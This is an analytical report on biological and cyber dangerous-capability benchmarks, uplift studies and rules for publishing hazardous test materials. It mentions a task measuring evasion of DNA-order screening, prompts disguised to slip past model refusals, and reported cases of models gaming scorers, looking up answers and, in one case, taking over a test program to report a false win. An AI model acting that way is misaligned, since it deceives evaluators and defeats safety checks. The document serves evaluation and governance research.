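A lower WMDP score does not prove that a model has lost the knowledge. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) found that a simple filter came within 2 per cent of one unlearning method in every subject and outperformed another in chemistry. The questions a model should fail are at expert level, and the ones it should still answer come from an easier test, so a filter can do well by telling expert questions from ordinary ones. Such a filter is a safeguard that leaves the model's capability unchanged. Researchers need further tests to tell whether a model has lost the knowledge or a filter is blocking its answers. Li and colleagues, for example, tried to extract the answers from their models' internal activity and did only slightly better than chance.

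### The Virology Capabilities Test and its relatives

The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity research organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, is closer to laboratory work than WMDP is. Virology experts wrote and reviewed its questions, which cover laboratory methods and experiments that have gone wrong but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Each question has four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. A random guess would be right at most about 7 per cent of the time with four statements and 0.1 per cent with ten.

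*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the best model scored 43.8 per cent on the original test, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities averaged 22.1 per cent. The July 2026 version has 279 questions. Reflection AI used only the 107 that need no images, so its scores do not measure the skill of judging an experiment by looking at it, which matters a great deal in a laboratory.

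SecureBio also makes two similar tests, one more closely related to the hazard than the other. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test covers routine laboratory work, while the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers work with pathogens that biosecurity experts selected because of their potential use in weapons. The table shows Reflection AI's results from November 2026.

| Test | Questions | Human experts | Kimi K3 | Beam | Highest of 13 models |
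|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 200 | 33% | 59.3% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | 107 | 21.1% | 50.5% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 100 | 31% | 60.0% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

Beam came eighth on routine biology, joint third on virology and first on dangerous pathogens. A developer who had used only the routine biology test, the safest of the three, would have considered it an average model. The order near the top is uncertain, because a score based on about 100 questions has a margin of error of nearly 10 points. But all 13 models beat the experts' figure on the pathogen test, where the lowest score was 48.3 per cent. Reflection AI compared Beam only with other open models, so the table omits the leading closed ones.

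Despite these scores, Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited", its term for a model that adds no material risk beyond that already posed by comparable open models. Proxy tests can support this relative conclusion more easily than an absolute one, because they only have to rank models in roughly the right order, not show how much harm a score of 61 per cent makes possible. But if the existing models are already dangerous, a new model could pass this comparison and still be dangerous.

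A benchmark can also avoid writing down hazardous answers by measuring only refusals. *BioTIER* (2026) uses 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The scorer checks only whether the model gave a substantive answer, so the benchmark needs no answer key. Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk requests, the second-highest rate among the 13 models. Its test scores are at expert level, but its safeguards fail on about a third of plain requests.

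### Public and private tiers at Meta

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biological and chemical tests into three tiers. The public tier includes WMDP. One private tier covers dual-use skills and includes the Virology Capabilities Test. The other private tier covers high-risk skills and includes the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test and two of Meta's own tests.

One of Meta's tests keeps the laboratory work realistic and changes only the organism. Experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to dangerous ones. They wrote 60 full laboratory procedures for them, including variations for different conditions, and turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions about missing, incorrect or next steps. Meta keeps even this test private, presumably because procedures for such close substitutes could help an attacker.

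The results suggest that the private tiers measure something that WMDP does not. On WMDP's biology questions, two of the older open models in the report scored almost the same, Llama 4 Maverick 86.4 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 86.3 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Llama 4 Maverick scored 27.3 per cent and gpt-oss-120b 40.7 per cent, a gap unlikely to be due to chance.

Some of the drop in scores from WMDP to the virology test comes from the stricter format. On Meta's other private test, gpt-oss-120b scored 76.5 per cent on questions with one right answer and 42.2 per cent on questions with several. But the format does not easily explain the gap between gpt-oss-120b and Llama 4 Maverick, because Maverick scored nearly as high on the questions with several right answers, at 40.7 per cent.

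Code World Model, the programming model Meta was assessing, scored below both of them on all these tests, and Meta released its weights. Outsiders can easily repeat only the public part of this assessment. Meta also did not test what happens if a malicious user retrains the model, a significant omission because anyone can download it.

### ABC-Bench and the steps of a longer process

A model that can answer questions about laboratory work may still be unable to do it. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on tasks that require biological software and programming, and sets out seven principles for such benchmarks. A benchmark should measure skills that could help someone cause serious harm, while revealing as little hazardous information as possible. It should test models as agents with suitable tools, cover a variety of skills, and include successive steps on a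 route to harm. It should also be scored objectively, run quickly enough to keep up with new models, and include a precisely defined human comparison.

Two of these aims conflict, because a benchmark whose tasks cover more of a route to harm also describes more of that route. *ABC-Bench* covers only part of one such route.

In the Fragment Design task, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that a company could manufacture and a laboratory could join together. In Liquid Handling Robot, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. Both are ordinary research tasks. Screening Evasion tests whether an agent can get DNA past the checks that manufacturers use to catch dangerous orders. The skill it measures is the attack on the safeguard, so it is hardly a proxy. Liu and colleagues published the prompts for the two ordinary tasks and withheld the one for Screening Evasion.

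The scores below run from 0 to 1, with partial credit, and leave out attempts that the model refused. The percentage of attempts it refused is in brackets where this was more than 1 per cent.

| | Fragment Design | Screening Evasion | Liquid Handling Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 (58%) | Refused all | 0.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
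| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 (28%) | Refused all | 0.73 (10%) |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 (52%) | Too few answers (90%) | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 (50%) | Refused all | 1.00 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design covers only the 42 per cent of attempts that it did not refuse. For Screening Evasion, Liu and colleagues worded the prompt to hide its purpose, but the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models detected it and refused. The task therefore measured those models' safeguards, and their capability on it remains unknown.

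The comparison with human experts probably exaggerates the models' lead. Between 9 and 13 biologists attempted each task, with a five-hour limit. They had to submit code, though many biologists would normally use a specialised design program or work by hand. The experts also had different versions of the instructions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and suggest that earlier feedback might have improved the experts' results.

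Liu and colleagues also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. A person told OpenAI's o4-mini-high, a 2025 model, what was on the robot's worktop and passed on any error messages. Running the model's programs, the robot joined harmless DNA correctly in all three experiments. This is good evidence that the skill extends beyond simulations, although three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 30 per cent.

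Newer open models have nearly reached the maximum score on Fragment Design. In Reflection AI's tests, three of the 13 models solved it on every completed attempt. Kimi K3 had the highest average on Screening Evasion, at 46.2 per cent. These results are not comparable with those in the table, because Reflection AI gave no partial credit on Fragment Design and used a panel of three AI models to score Screening Evasion. Each task also has only ten DNA sequences.

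Beam averaged 27.9 per cent on Screening Evasion, or 51.6 per cent counting only the best of its three attempts at each sequence. It often assumed that the scorer would not check an important part of its answer, and received little or no credit for those attempts. The score partly reflects how well a model guesses what the scorer checks, as it does on exploit benchmarks.

### Sequence benchmarks and simple statistics

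Chan and colleagues report that some benchmarks for models that work directly on DNA or protein sequences can be solved with simple statistics, such as the length of a sequence or the proportions of its components. If the hazardous examples in a collection happen to be longer than the harmless ones, a program that only measures length will score well without detecting anything hazardous, which Messick would call construct-irrelevant variance.

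*SafeBench-Seq* (Khan, 2025) tests whether programs that classify proteins as hazardous or harmless rely on shortcuts such as protein length or composition. One check shuffles each protein's amino acids, which preserves their proportions but destroys their order. If a program scores as well on the shuffled proteins, it was not using the order. Another check trains a program on length or composition alone.

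Closely related proteins can also inflate a score. If one member of a family is in the training set and another is in the test set, a program can succeed by recognising the resemblance. Khan put each group of similar proteins entirely in one set or the other. Splitting the proteins at random, which is easier and more common, made the programs look substantially more reliable than they were on unfamiliar families.

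### Whether test scores predict laboratory success

The best direct evidence about laboratory work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Participants worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. Their five tasks modelled the process of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a laboratory virus that is not known to cause disease. These tasks were also a proxy, but they required real equipment and manual skill.

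Hong and colleagues chose the models partly for their high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and the models' safety filters were off. If high scores on that test meant that a model could guide a beginner through laboratory work, the group with AI should have done much better.

People with AI did not complete the three core tasks at a higher rate. Four of the 77 with AI (5.2 per cent) completed them, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with AI and 55.3 per cent without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the individual steps, even when they didn't finish.

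The models may still have helped. Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent, but so few people finished in either group that it had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they combined the results of all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. That range is consistent with a slight disadvantage or a substantial benefit, but it makes a very large average benefit unlikely for those models and users.

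Tests on a computer gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and *ABC-Bench*. The novices' answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI did better than experts without it on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. Models working alone often did better than the novices who used AI.

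The last result helps explain the difference between the two studies. In a written test, a novice can give the model the question and copy its answer, so the novice's score depends largely on the model's. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions, notice when something looks wrong and describe the problem well enough to get useful help. Hong and colleagues found that 40 per cent of participants with access to AI never showed it a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

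The models also made mistakes that novices may not have recognised. In the task of joining pieces of DNA, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. An expert might have caught these errors, so the trial is weaker evidence of what a trained biologist could do with the same models.

Studies of written plans fall between the two. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compared plans that non-experts wrote using an unreleased Amazon model with plans that non-experts wrote using ordinary internet searches. Expert reviewers sometimes rated the instructions in the AI-assisted plans as equal to an expert's, but the study confirmed a material benefit only for radiological weapons, not chemical, biological or nuclear ones. A model can therefore produce expert-quality text without improving the whole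 plan enough to count as a material benefit.

Reflection AI ran a smaller planning study in which ten people used an early version of Beam and ten used Kimi K3. Each had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Seventeen of the 20 plans scored zero. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi K3 group's total. Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but the study cannot support this because it had no comparison group working without an AI model. The single high score also matters more than the averages, since one capable attacker may be enough to cause a disaster.

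Even the scoring guide for that study was a proxy. Its designers left out several key requirements so that the guide would not be hazardous. A plan could therefore score well without meeting those requirements.

All this evidence is going out of date quickly. The models in the laboratory trial are more than a year old, and users have had more time to learn how to work with them. According to a later analysis cited by Chan and colleagues, researchers overstate the difficulty of hands-on work and so underestimate the risk. A laboratory trial with current models would best settle this, but it would take months, and several new models could come out in that time. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of such trials for more capable models.

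## What dual-use research rules say about publishing

Designers who withhold a hazardous prompt, as Liu and colleagues did with one of the three prompts in *ABC-Bench*, can draw on older rules from the life sciences and older customs from computer security. The rules mostly concern which experiments scientists may do, while the customs mostly concern when a researcher should tell the public about a flaw. Neither was developed for benchmarks, and each fits some benchmarks better than others.

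### Experiments that need approval

The National Research Council's *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004) strongly influenced American thinking about dual-use biology. Usually called the Fink report after its committee's chair, the geneticist Gerald Fink, it proposed that scientists get approval from a local biosafety committee before doing any of seven kinds of "experiments of concern". These would make a vaccine ineffective, give a microbe resistance to useful drugs, make it more harmful or more contagious, change which species it infects, help it escape detection, or make an agent or toxin usable as a weapon. About 400 American institutions already had such committees. Scientists and journals would still decide what to publish, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Module 1.0*.

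All seven categories describe something a scientist does to an organism or toxin. Someone who writes test questions about virology does none of these things, so a biosafety committee would have no experiment to approve, even if the answer key explained how to do one. A benchmark designer could still use the categories to spot questions that need expert review.

### The H5N1 papers

The Fink report also led to the creation of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). In 2011 the board considered two papers about H5N1 bird flu, one from Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and the other from Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin. Both teams had altered the virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded the work, and *Science* and *Nature* planned to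 publish it.

The board deliberated for five and a half weeks, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. On November 21 it recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but withhold the methods and data from the public. The advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that *Nature*'s editor, Philip Campbell, recognised the motive for the request but argued that full details were essential for public health.

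Flu researchers and health officials in many countries had good reasons to want the missing details. American officials looked for a way to share the details only with them, but had none in place by the following spring. In March 2012 the board considered revised versions of both papers. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that it voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after further revision. The government agreed on April 20, according to The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt*, and both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

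The board originally proposed something like publishing a benchmark's scores while withholding its tasks and answers. The proposal failed partly because nobody had prepared a way to give the withheld material to people who needed it. The review came after the scientists had finished their work, when it was too late to choose a safer experiment. Benchmark designers can avoid that problem by reviewing a task before anyone writes its solution. But *ExploitGym* alone has 898 tasks, so they could not review each one nearly as closely as the board reviewed two papers. The divided vote on Fouchier's paper also suggests that equally competent reviewers might disagree about the same answer key.

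### American rules in late 2026

The government issued its first general policy on overseeing dual-use biology the day before the board changed its mind. After several revisions, the 2024 version covered risky work with listed pathogens and experiments that might make a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. It required scientists and their institutions to identify such work and manage its risks, but did not generally forbid it.

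In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous, and called for a new policy. That policy, released in July 2026, bars federal funding for research that seeks or risks any of seven dangerous outcomes and could seriously harm society. The outcomes resemble those in the Fink report, with additions such as recreating an extinct pathogen. Research that only might lead to one of them needs a recommendation from an independent review body.

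This system is only partly in place in early December 2026. Agencies and institutions have deadlines from October 2026 to January 2027, and the 2025 suspension continues until the new guidance and review process are ready. The rules apply to scientists and institutions that receive federal life sciences funding, and those who break them can lose it for up to five years. Others need not comply, though the policy encourages them to adopt similar oversight. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology argues that stopping the prohibited research would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

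The policy leaves publication decisions mostly to journals. It advises them to consider stricter review for risky papers. Scientists must describe the precautions they took if a journal asks. The policy does not prohibit purely computational research unless it involves a country, institution or person that the government considers a security concern. It never mentions benchmarks, and most biological ones fall outside it because they are purely computational.

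One sentence in the policy might still apply to some benchmarks: research institutions "will avoid public release of information compromising national security". Such information could include a hazardous answer key, but the policy gives no procedure for deciding whether it does. A laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues would be easier to classify because the participants handle real biological material. It would need review if it might produce one of the seven outcomes.

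The World Health Organization's *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) is broader but has no legal force. It is for governments, research institutions, funders, publishers and individual scientists, and it covers research from the first proposal to publication. A benchmark designer could take from it the principle that responsibility for a risk is shared among people and across stages of the work. For example, a funder can ask about hazardous questions before paying for them, and a journal can ask again before publishing the answers. The framework leaves the details to countries and institutions and sets no standard for releasing test materials.

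### Disclosure in computer security

Computer security specialists have argued for decades about how to reveal software flaws. Under *full disclosure*, a researcher immediately publishes everything about a flaw, sometimes including an exploit. Supporters argue that attackers may already know about the flaw and that companies are slow to fix flaws without public pressure. Under *coordinated disclosure*, the researcher privately tells the software's maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay.

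Coordinated disclosure has become the usual practice, but it keeps some of the pressure on software companies by setting a deadline. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which handles flaw reports, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero team allows 90 days and, if a fix arrives in time, normally waits another 30 so that users can install it. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues found some evidence that pressure works. In their 2010 study of software patches, disclosure made a company nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

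Coordinated disclosure assumes that a flaw has a maker who can fix it. This is true of the flaws in *ExploitGym*, all of which had patches before Wang and colleagues published. It is only partly true of jailbreaks. A company can retrain a model it hosts or add a filter, but it cannot change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. The same jailbreak may also work on models from many companies, and no well-established body coordinates their responses. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposed standard reports for flaws in AI models and a shared system for sending them to every affected company. Hazardous biological knowledge has no maker who could fix it, so waiting 90 days to publish it would achieve nothing.

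Even with software, waiting until a fix exists isn't always enough, as GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits showed. A benchmark designer can wait until most users have installed the fix, but this may never happen for old routers and industrial machines.

The *Menlo Report* (2012), published by the US Department of Homeland Security, adapts the ethics of medical research to research on computers and networks, and it covers risks that disclosure customs do not. Its four principles are respect for persons, beneficence, justice, and respect for law and public interest. Beneficence means weighing likely harms against likely benefits, including for people who never agreed to take part. For an exploit benchmark, those people include users of unpatched software. Justice concerns who carries the burden. A hospital that cannot replace its old machines may bear most of the risk from a published exploit, while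 AI companies get most of the benefit from the benchmark.

The *Menlo Report* is guidance, but conferences can make similar ideas conditions for publication. Since its 2025 edition, USENIX Security, a leading security conference, has required authors to discuss the ethics of their work. It also expects them to share their research materials or justify withholding them. These two requirements may conflict for an exploit benchmark.

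### Export controls

Sending an exploit-writing tool abroad can also require a licence. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which about 40 countries coordinate their export controls, added controls related to "intrusion software" in 2013. These controls bind researchers only through members' national laws. The controls cover tools for creating, delivering or commanding intrusion software and some technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

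Researchers objected that the wording could stop them from reporting a flaw to a foreign company. In 2017 the members therefore exempted technology that people share to get a flaw fixed or to respond to an attack. The United States, whose version took effect in 2022, also allows many other cybersecurity exports without an individual licence. That permission has limits, including on exports to some foreign governments and to buyers the exporter has reason to know will break into systems.

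These exemptions don't fit benchmarks well. Sending an exploit to the maker of the flawed software would normally qualify as reporting a flaw, but sending it to a laboratory for testing a model would not. A harness that directs a model to write exploits might count as a tool for creating intrusion software. Software that anyone can obtain freely is mostly exempt, so a designer may face fewer export restrictions when publishing the harness than when sharing it privately with a few vetted foreign researchers.

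Export law can apply to biology papers too. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get a licence before sending the revised H5N1 manuscript to *Science*, and granted it in April 2012. The controls on pathogens and on software differ, but both can affect a designer who shares restricted material across borders, so WMDP's designers had good reason to involve lawyers.

### When publishing helps defenders

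Neither tradition explains why some information is more dangerous than other information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Information Hazards* (2011), defines an *information hazard* as a risk that comes from spreading true information that could cause harm or help someone cause it. His categories include *data hazards*, where specific details such as a pathogen's genetic sequence are dangerous; *idea hazards*, where a general idea is dangerous even without the details; and *attention hazards*, where drawing attention to something already public is dangerous.

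A benchmark can pose data, idea and attention hazards. Its reference solutions are data hazards. A result showing that a model can complete a particular attack may be an idea hazard, because attackers can learn from it that the attempt is worthwhile. A list of the most useful old flaws may be an attention hazard even if every flaw on it is public. Withholding the solutions deals only with the data hazard.

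*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) identifies several factors that determine whether publication does more harm than good. Publication adds little to the danger if attackers would have found the information anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders if they have the resources to look for a solution, an effective solution exists, and they can spread it easily.

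An invented example shows how much this can demand of defenders. Suppose publication increases the number of attacks by a proportion *g*, and the defences it makes possible stop a share *d* of all attacks that would otherwise succeed. The number of successful attacks is then multiplied by (1 + *g*)(1 − *d*), so it falls only if

*d* > *g* / (1 + *g*)

If publication doubles the number of attacks (*g* = 1), the new defences have to stop more than half of them. If it adds 10 per cent, they have to stop just over 9 per cent.

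Shevlane and Dafoe argue that disclosing software flaws often helps defenders more than attackers, because one company can write a patch and send it to millions of users. They think AI researchers have applied this conclusion to AI too readily. AI misuse may exploit weaknesses in people or institutions. Convincing fake text, for example, exploits people's tendency to believe what they read, which no patch can fix. They conclude that researchers cannot assume openness will help defenders more, but not that AI research should be secret.

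Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made a related argument in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), but with more emphasis on what attackers already have. They want researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond that from search engines and existing tools, and they found that most studies of misuse had not done this. They are mainly asking for evidence rather than disputing Shevlane and Dafoe, whose first factor is similar. Judging releases by marginal risk can also justify a long series of them, each adding little to the one before.

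The difference between AI and software has also narrowed. A company can protect every user of a hosted model within hours, faster than most software makers can update their customers' machines. The Firefox exploits show that a published software fix can also help attackers.

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors are therefore more useful for judging each part of a benchmark than for judging AI as a whole. An exploit for a vulnerability whose patch is widely installed gives attackers little, and defenders can use it to test other protections. No patch exists for a harness that makes any model better at attacking, although security teams can use it too. Nearly every factor weighs against publishing instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

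### What AI rules ask for

Three sets of official AI rules and guidance from 2025 and 2026 deal with dangerous capabilities.

| | Is it binding? | Whom does it cover? | Does it mention releasing test materials? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI (July 2025) | No, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding duties in the EU's AI Act | Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models on the EU market, for its safety chapter | Companies give samples to the regulator, but need not publish their tests |
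| NIST's draft guidance on misuse risk (January 2025) | No | Mainly developers of powerful general-purpose models | It encourages openness about risk management, but has no release standard for benchmarks |
| US framework for testing advanced models (August 2026) | No | Developers that choose to take part | The order behind it does not, and the government had not published the framework by mid-October |

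The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter test for risks that include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. They send the EU's AI Office a report with random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. A sample from an exploit test could include a working exploit, so the AI Office also needs to store these reports securely. The public gets at most a summary, from which a company may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal commercial secrets.

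The NIST guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, sets out practices for anticipating how people might misuse a model, measuring the risk and deciding whether to release the model. It treats the model as the dual-use item and tests mainly as a way to assess it, so it gives much less help to someone designing a test that is itself hazardous.

The American framework comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The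 order rules out using this process as a mandatory licence and does not cover biological or chemical tests.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that agencies met the August 1 deadline after Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, but that the framework is unclassified and unpublished. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers among the uncertainties. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in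 name only".

The government has a separate route for testing. In May, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before and after release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the companies may supply versions with fewer safeguards or none. The agreements do not give independent researchers the same access.

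None of these three documents gives a university team guidance on whether to publish an exploit, a biological answer key or a run log. They cover companies that build models, but academics and non-profits write many of the benchmarks. The life-science policy applies to some of those institutions through their funding but focuses on experiments. Export controls also apply to them, but depend more on who receives a file and how than on how much harm it could do. None of these AI rules would require anyone to review a hazardous answer key before an independent team with no federal funding published it online.

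Classification avoids the release problem, but as with other private benchmarks, outsiders cannot check the tasks or the scoring. The order allows the government to share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but an assessment without the tasks would not be enough for them to do so.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check on its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which already have secure facilities and technical staff, act as independent assessors. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the attack tests classified but publishing a rough measure of computing power or capability, so that developers know whether their models will face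 review. Publishing that measure would make the process more predictable, but only the independent assessors would give someone outside the agencies a chance to check whether the tests work.

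## Deciding which parts of a benchmark to release

Benchmark designers have no rule for which files to publish, and teams with similar benchmarks have made quite different choices. These choices are easier to judge one kind of file at a time, by weighing how much the file would help an attacker who can already read everything public against how much everyone else would lose without it.

Authors may have to justify anything they withhold, as they do at USENIX Security. The open-science rule reprinted in *ExploitBench* (2026) allows safety and disclosure concerns as reasons, but encourages authors to offer a partial, synthetic or redacted version when they can't share the original.

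### Tasks and environments

Attackers learn very little from a task built on an old, patched flaw. Wang and colleagues took every flaw in *ExploitGym* from public databases and bug trackers, where anyone can look it up. If a flaw is unpatched, even the name of the program helps an attacker know where to search. Heldt and colleagues, whose study included unpatched flaws, refer to their five pieces of software by code labels and do not name the types of weakness involved.

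Releasing the environments saves an attacker more work. For each vulnerability in *BountyBench*, Zhang and colleagues had to install the affected system, start its servers and fill its databases before anyone could attack it. A determined attacker could do the same for one program, so a ready-made copy is mostly a convenience.

An exploit benchmark is especially useful to someone who wants to train a model to attack. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that scored well. This requires tasks, a way to reset them and an automatic scorer, which is roughly what an exploit benchmark consists of. The full title of *KaliBench* even includes "verifiable rewards", the usual term for scores that a program can compute during such training. Withholding the reference solutions would not prevent this use,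 because the model looks for its own solutions. Leading AI companies can build their own training environments, so a public benchmark would probably help smaller groups most, such as those adapting an open-weight model.

If designers withhold the environments, nobody else can test a new model or look for broken tasks. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran et al., 2026) tests whether models can break 191 cryptographic schemes, mostly entries in NIST competitions to choose new standards. Many of the schemes had no known practical attack, so the researchers also made weaker versions, for example with shorter keys. These changes sometimes broke a scheme by accident, and eight or nine of each model's successes only exploited such mistakes. The researchers found these and reported them separately, but another team would need the environments to look for any they missed.

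### Reference solutions

Exploits are the most dangerous thing a benchmark can contain if they still work. *CyberChainBench* (2026) tests attacks on smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, and it releases its reference exploits. All of them concern incidents in a public collection, and each targeted contract has since been patched, abandoned or emptied of money. The paper concludes that the exploits give "no non-public uplift to attackers". This is convincing for those contracts, but less so for other contracts that share their code.

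Cybench and BountyBench were also released openly. Cybench's puzzles come from past contests, and BountyBench uses flaws that had already earned their finders a reward. Openness mainly harmed the reliability of the measurements, as when GPT-5 looked up Cybench answers online during a test. Some of *ExploitGym*'s kernel tasks raise the same concern because complete exploits for them were already public. Removing those exploits from the tasks made the test fairer but did little to protect computers from attack.

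Withholding reference solutions makes it harder for outsiders to check the tasks and the scorer. A designer can partly offset this by writing a scorer that doesn't depend on any particular attack.

### Harnesses and scorers

*MobileCybench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for 13 Android apps. It has 495 automatic checks, called probes, each for a property that should hold whatever an attacker does. For example, Home Assistant, an app that controls household devices, can unlock the front door when the owner's phone arrives, so no other app on the phone should be able to change the owner's recorded location. After a model's attack is replayed, the probe compares the location on the server with the original one. The probe contains no attack, and it can detect attacks that nobody had thought of when it was written.

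Replacing the probes would take a lot of work. Zhang, Huang and colleagues spent about 30 hours on each app, nearly 400 hours in total. General checks, such as whether an app crashes, would not have been enough, because they ran in 80 of the 124 successful attacks and detected none of them. Probes written for the particular app detected all 124.

Publishing the probes gives attackers a list of what each app needs to protect, though a competent attacker could work out most of it from the app's public source code. Publication does more harm to the benchmark. The researchers hid the probes from the models they tested, but future models may have seen the probes and could target whatever the probes check.

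The rest of a harness is often standard software. *CryptanalysisBench* runs on an existing framework for testing agents, so withholding the framework would achieve nothing. There is more reason to restrict a harness that makes models much better at attacking, because it would also work on new targets.

Instructions to the model can also be sensitive. Fluri and colleagues published theirs in full, including a passage arguing that refusing to take part would be a mistake. Somebody could reuse that argument for a worse purpose, though it did not stop the safeguards of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 from blocking the tests.

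### Run logs and scores

The log of a successful run contains the attack and is also the best evidence of what the model did. Zhang, Huang and colleagues withheld all their logs. Their paper reports that Claude Opus 5 refused in 42.4 per cent of its runs, even though Anthropic had approved the account for security work. It also reports that models read a public security advisory in four of the 124 successful runs. Readers cannot check either figure without the logs. The count of four is a minimum, because the researchers had no log for ten of the 124 runs.

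Scores released without logs or exploits can be misleading. In the main tests of *CryptanalysisBench*, models broke 14 full-strength schemes that had no known practical attack, but Fluri and colleagues examined the attacks and found that only two used a real flaw in the design. Two others exploited gaps in the written specification, and the remaining ten exploited programming mistakes in the sample code. In an earlier version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program running the test and made it report a win.

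*PLCBench* (2026) tests attacks on the controllers that run industrial machinery, using real controllers and a simulated industrial process. As a compromise, its designers separate the evidence that others need to check their claims from the details that would let someone repeat a successful attack. They plan to publish the result of every run, with redacted timelines for a representative selection. A timeline could show when a model refused or changed its approach without giving the commands it used. However, the redacted details could hide a shortcut.

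Some logs are safe to publish whole. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) came with the reasoning log in which Claude Mythos Preview found the main idea for a faster attack on AES, a widely used cipher. The attack works only on a weakened version of AES, and the attacker would have to get about 2^105 messages of their choice encrypted, which is impractical.

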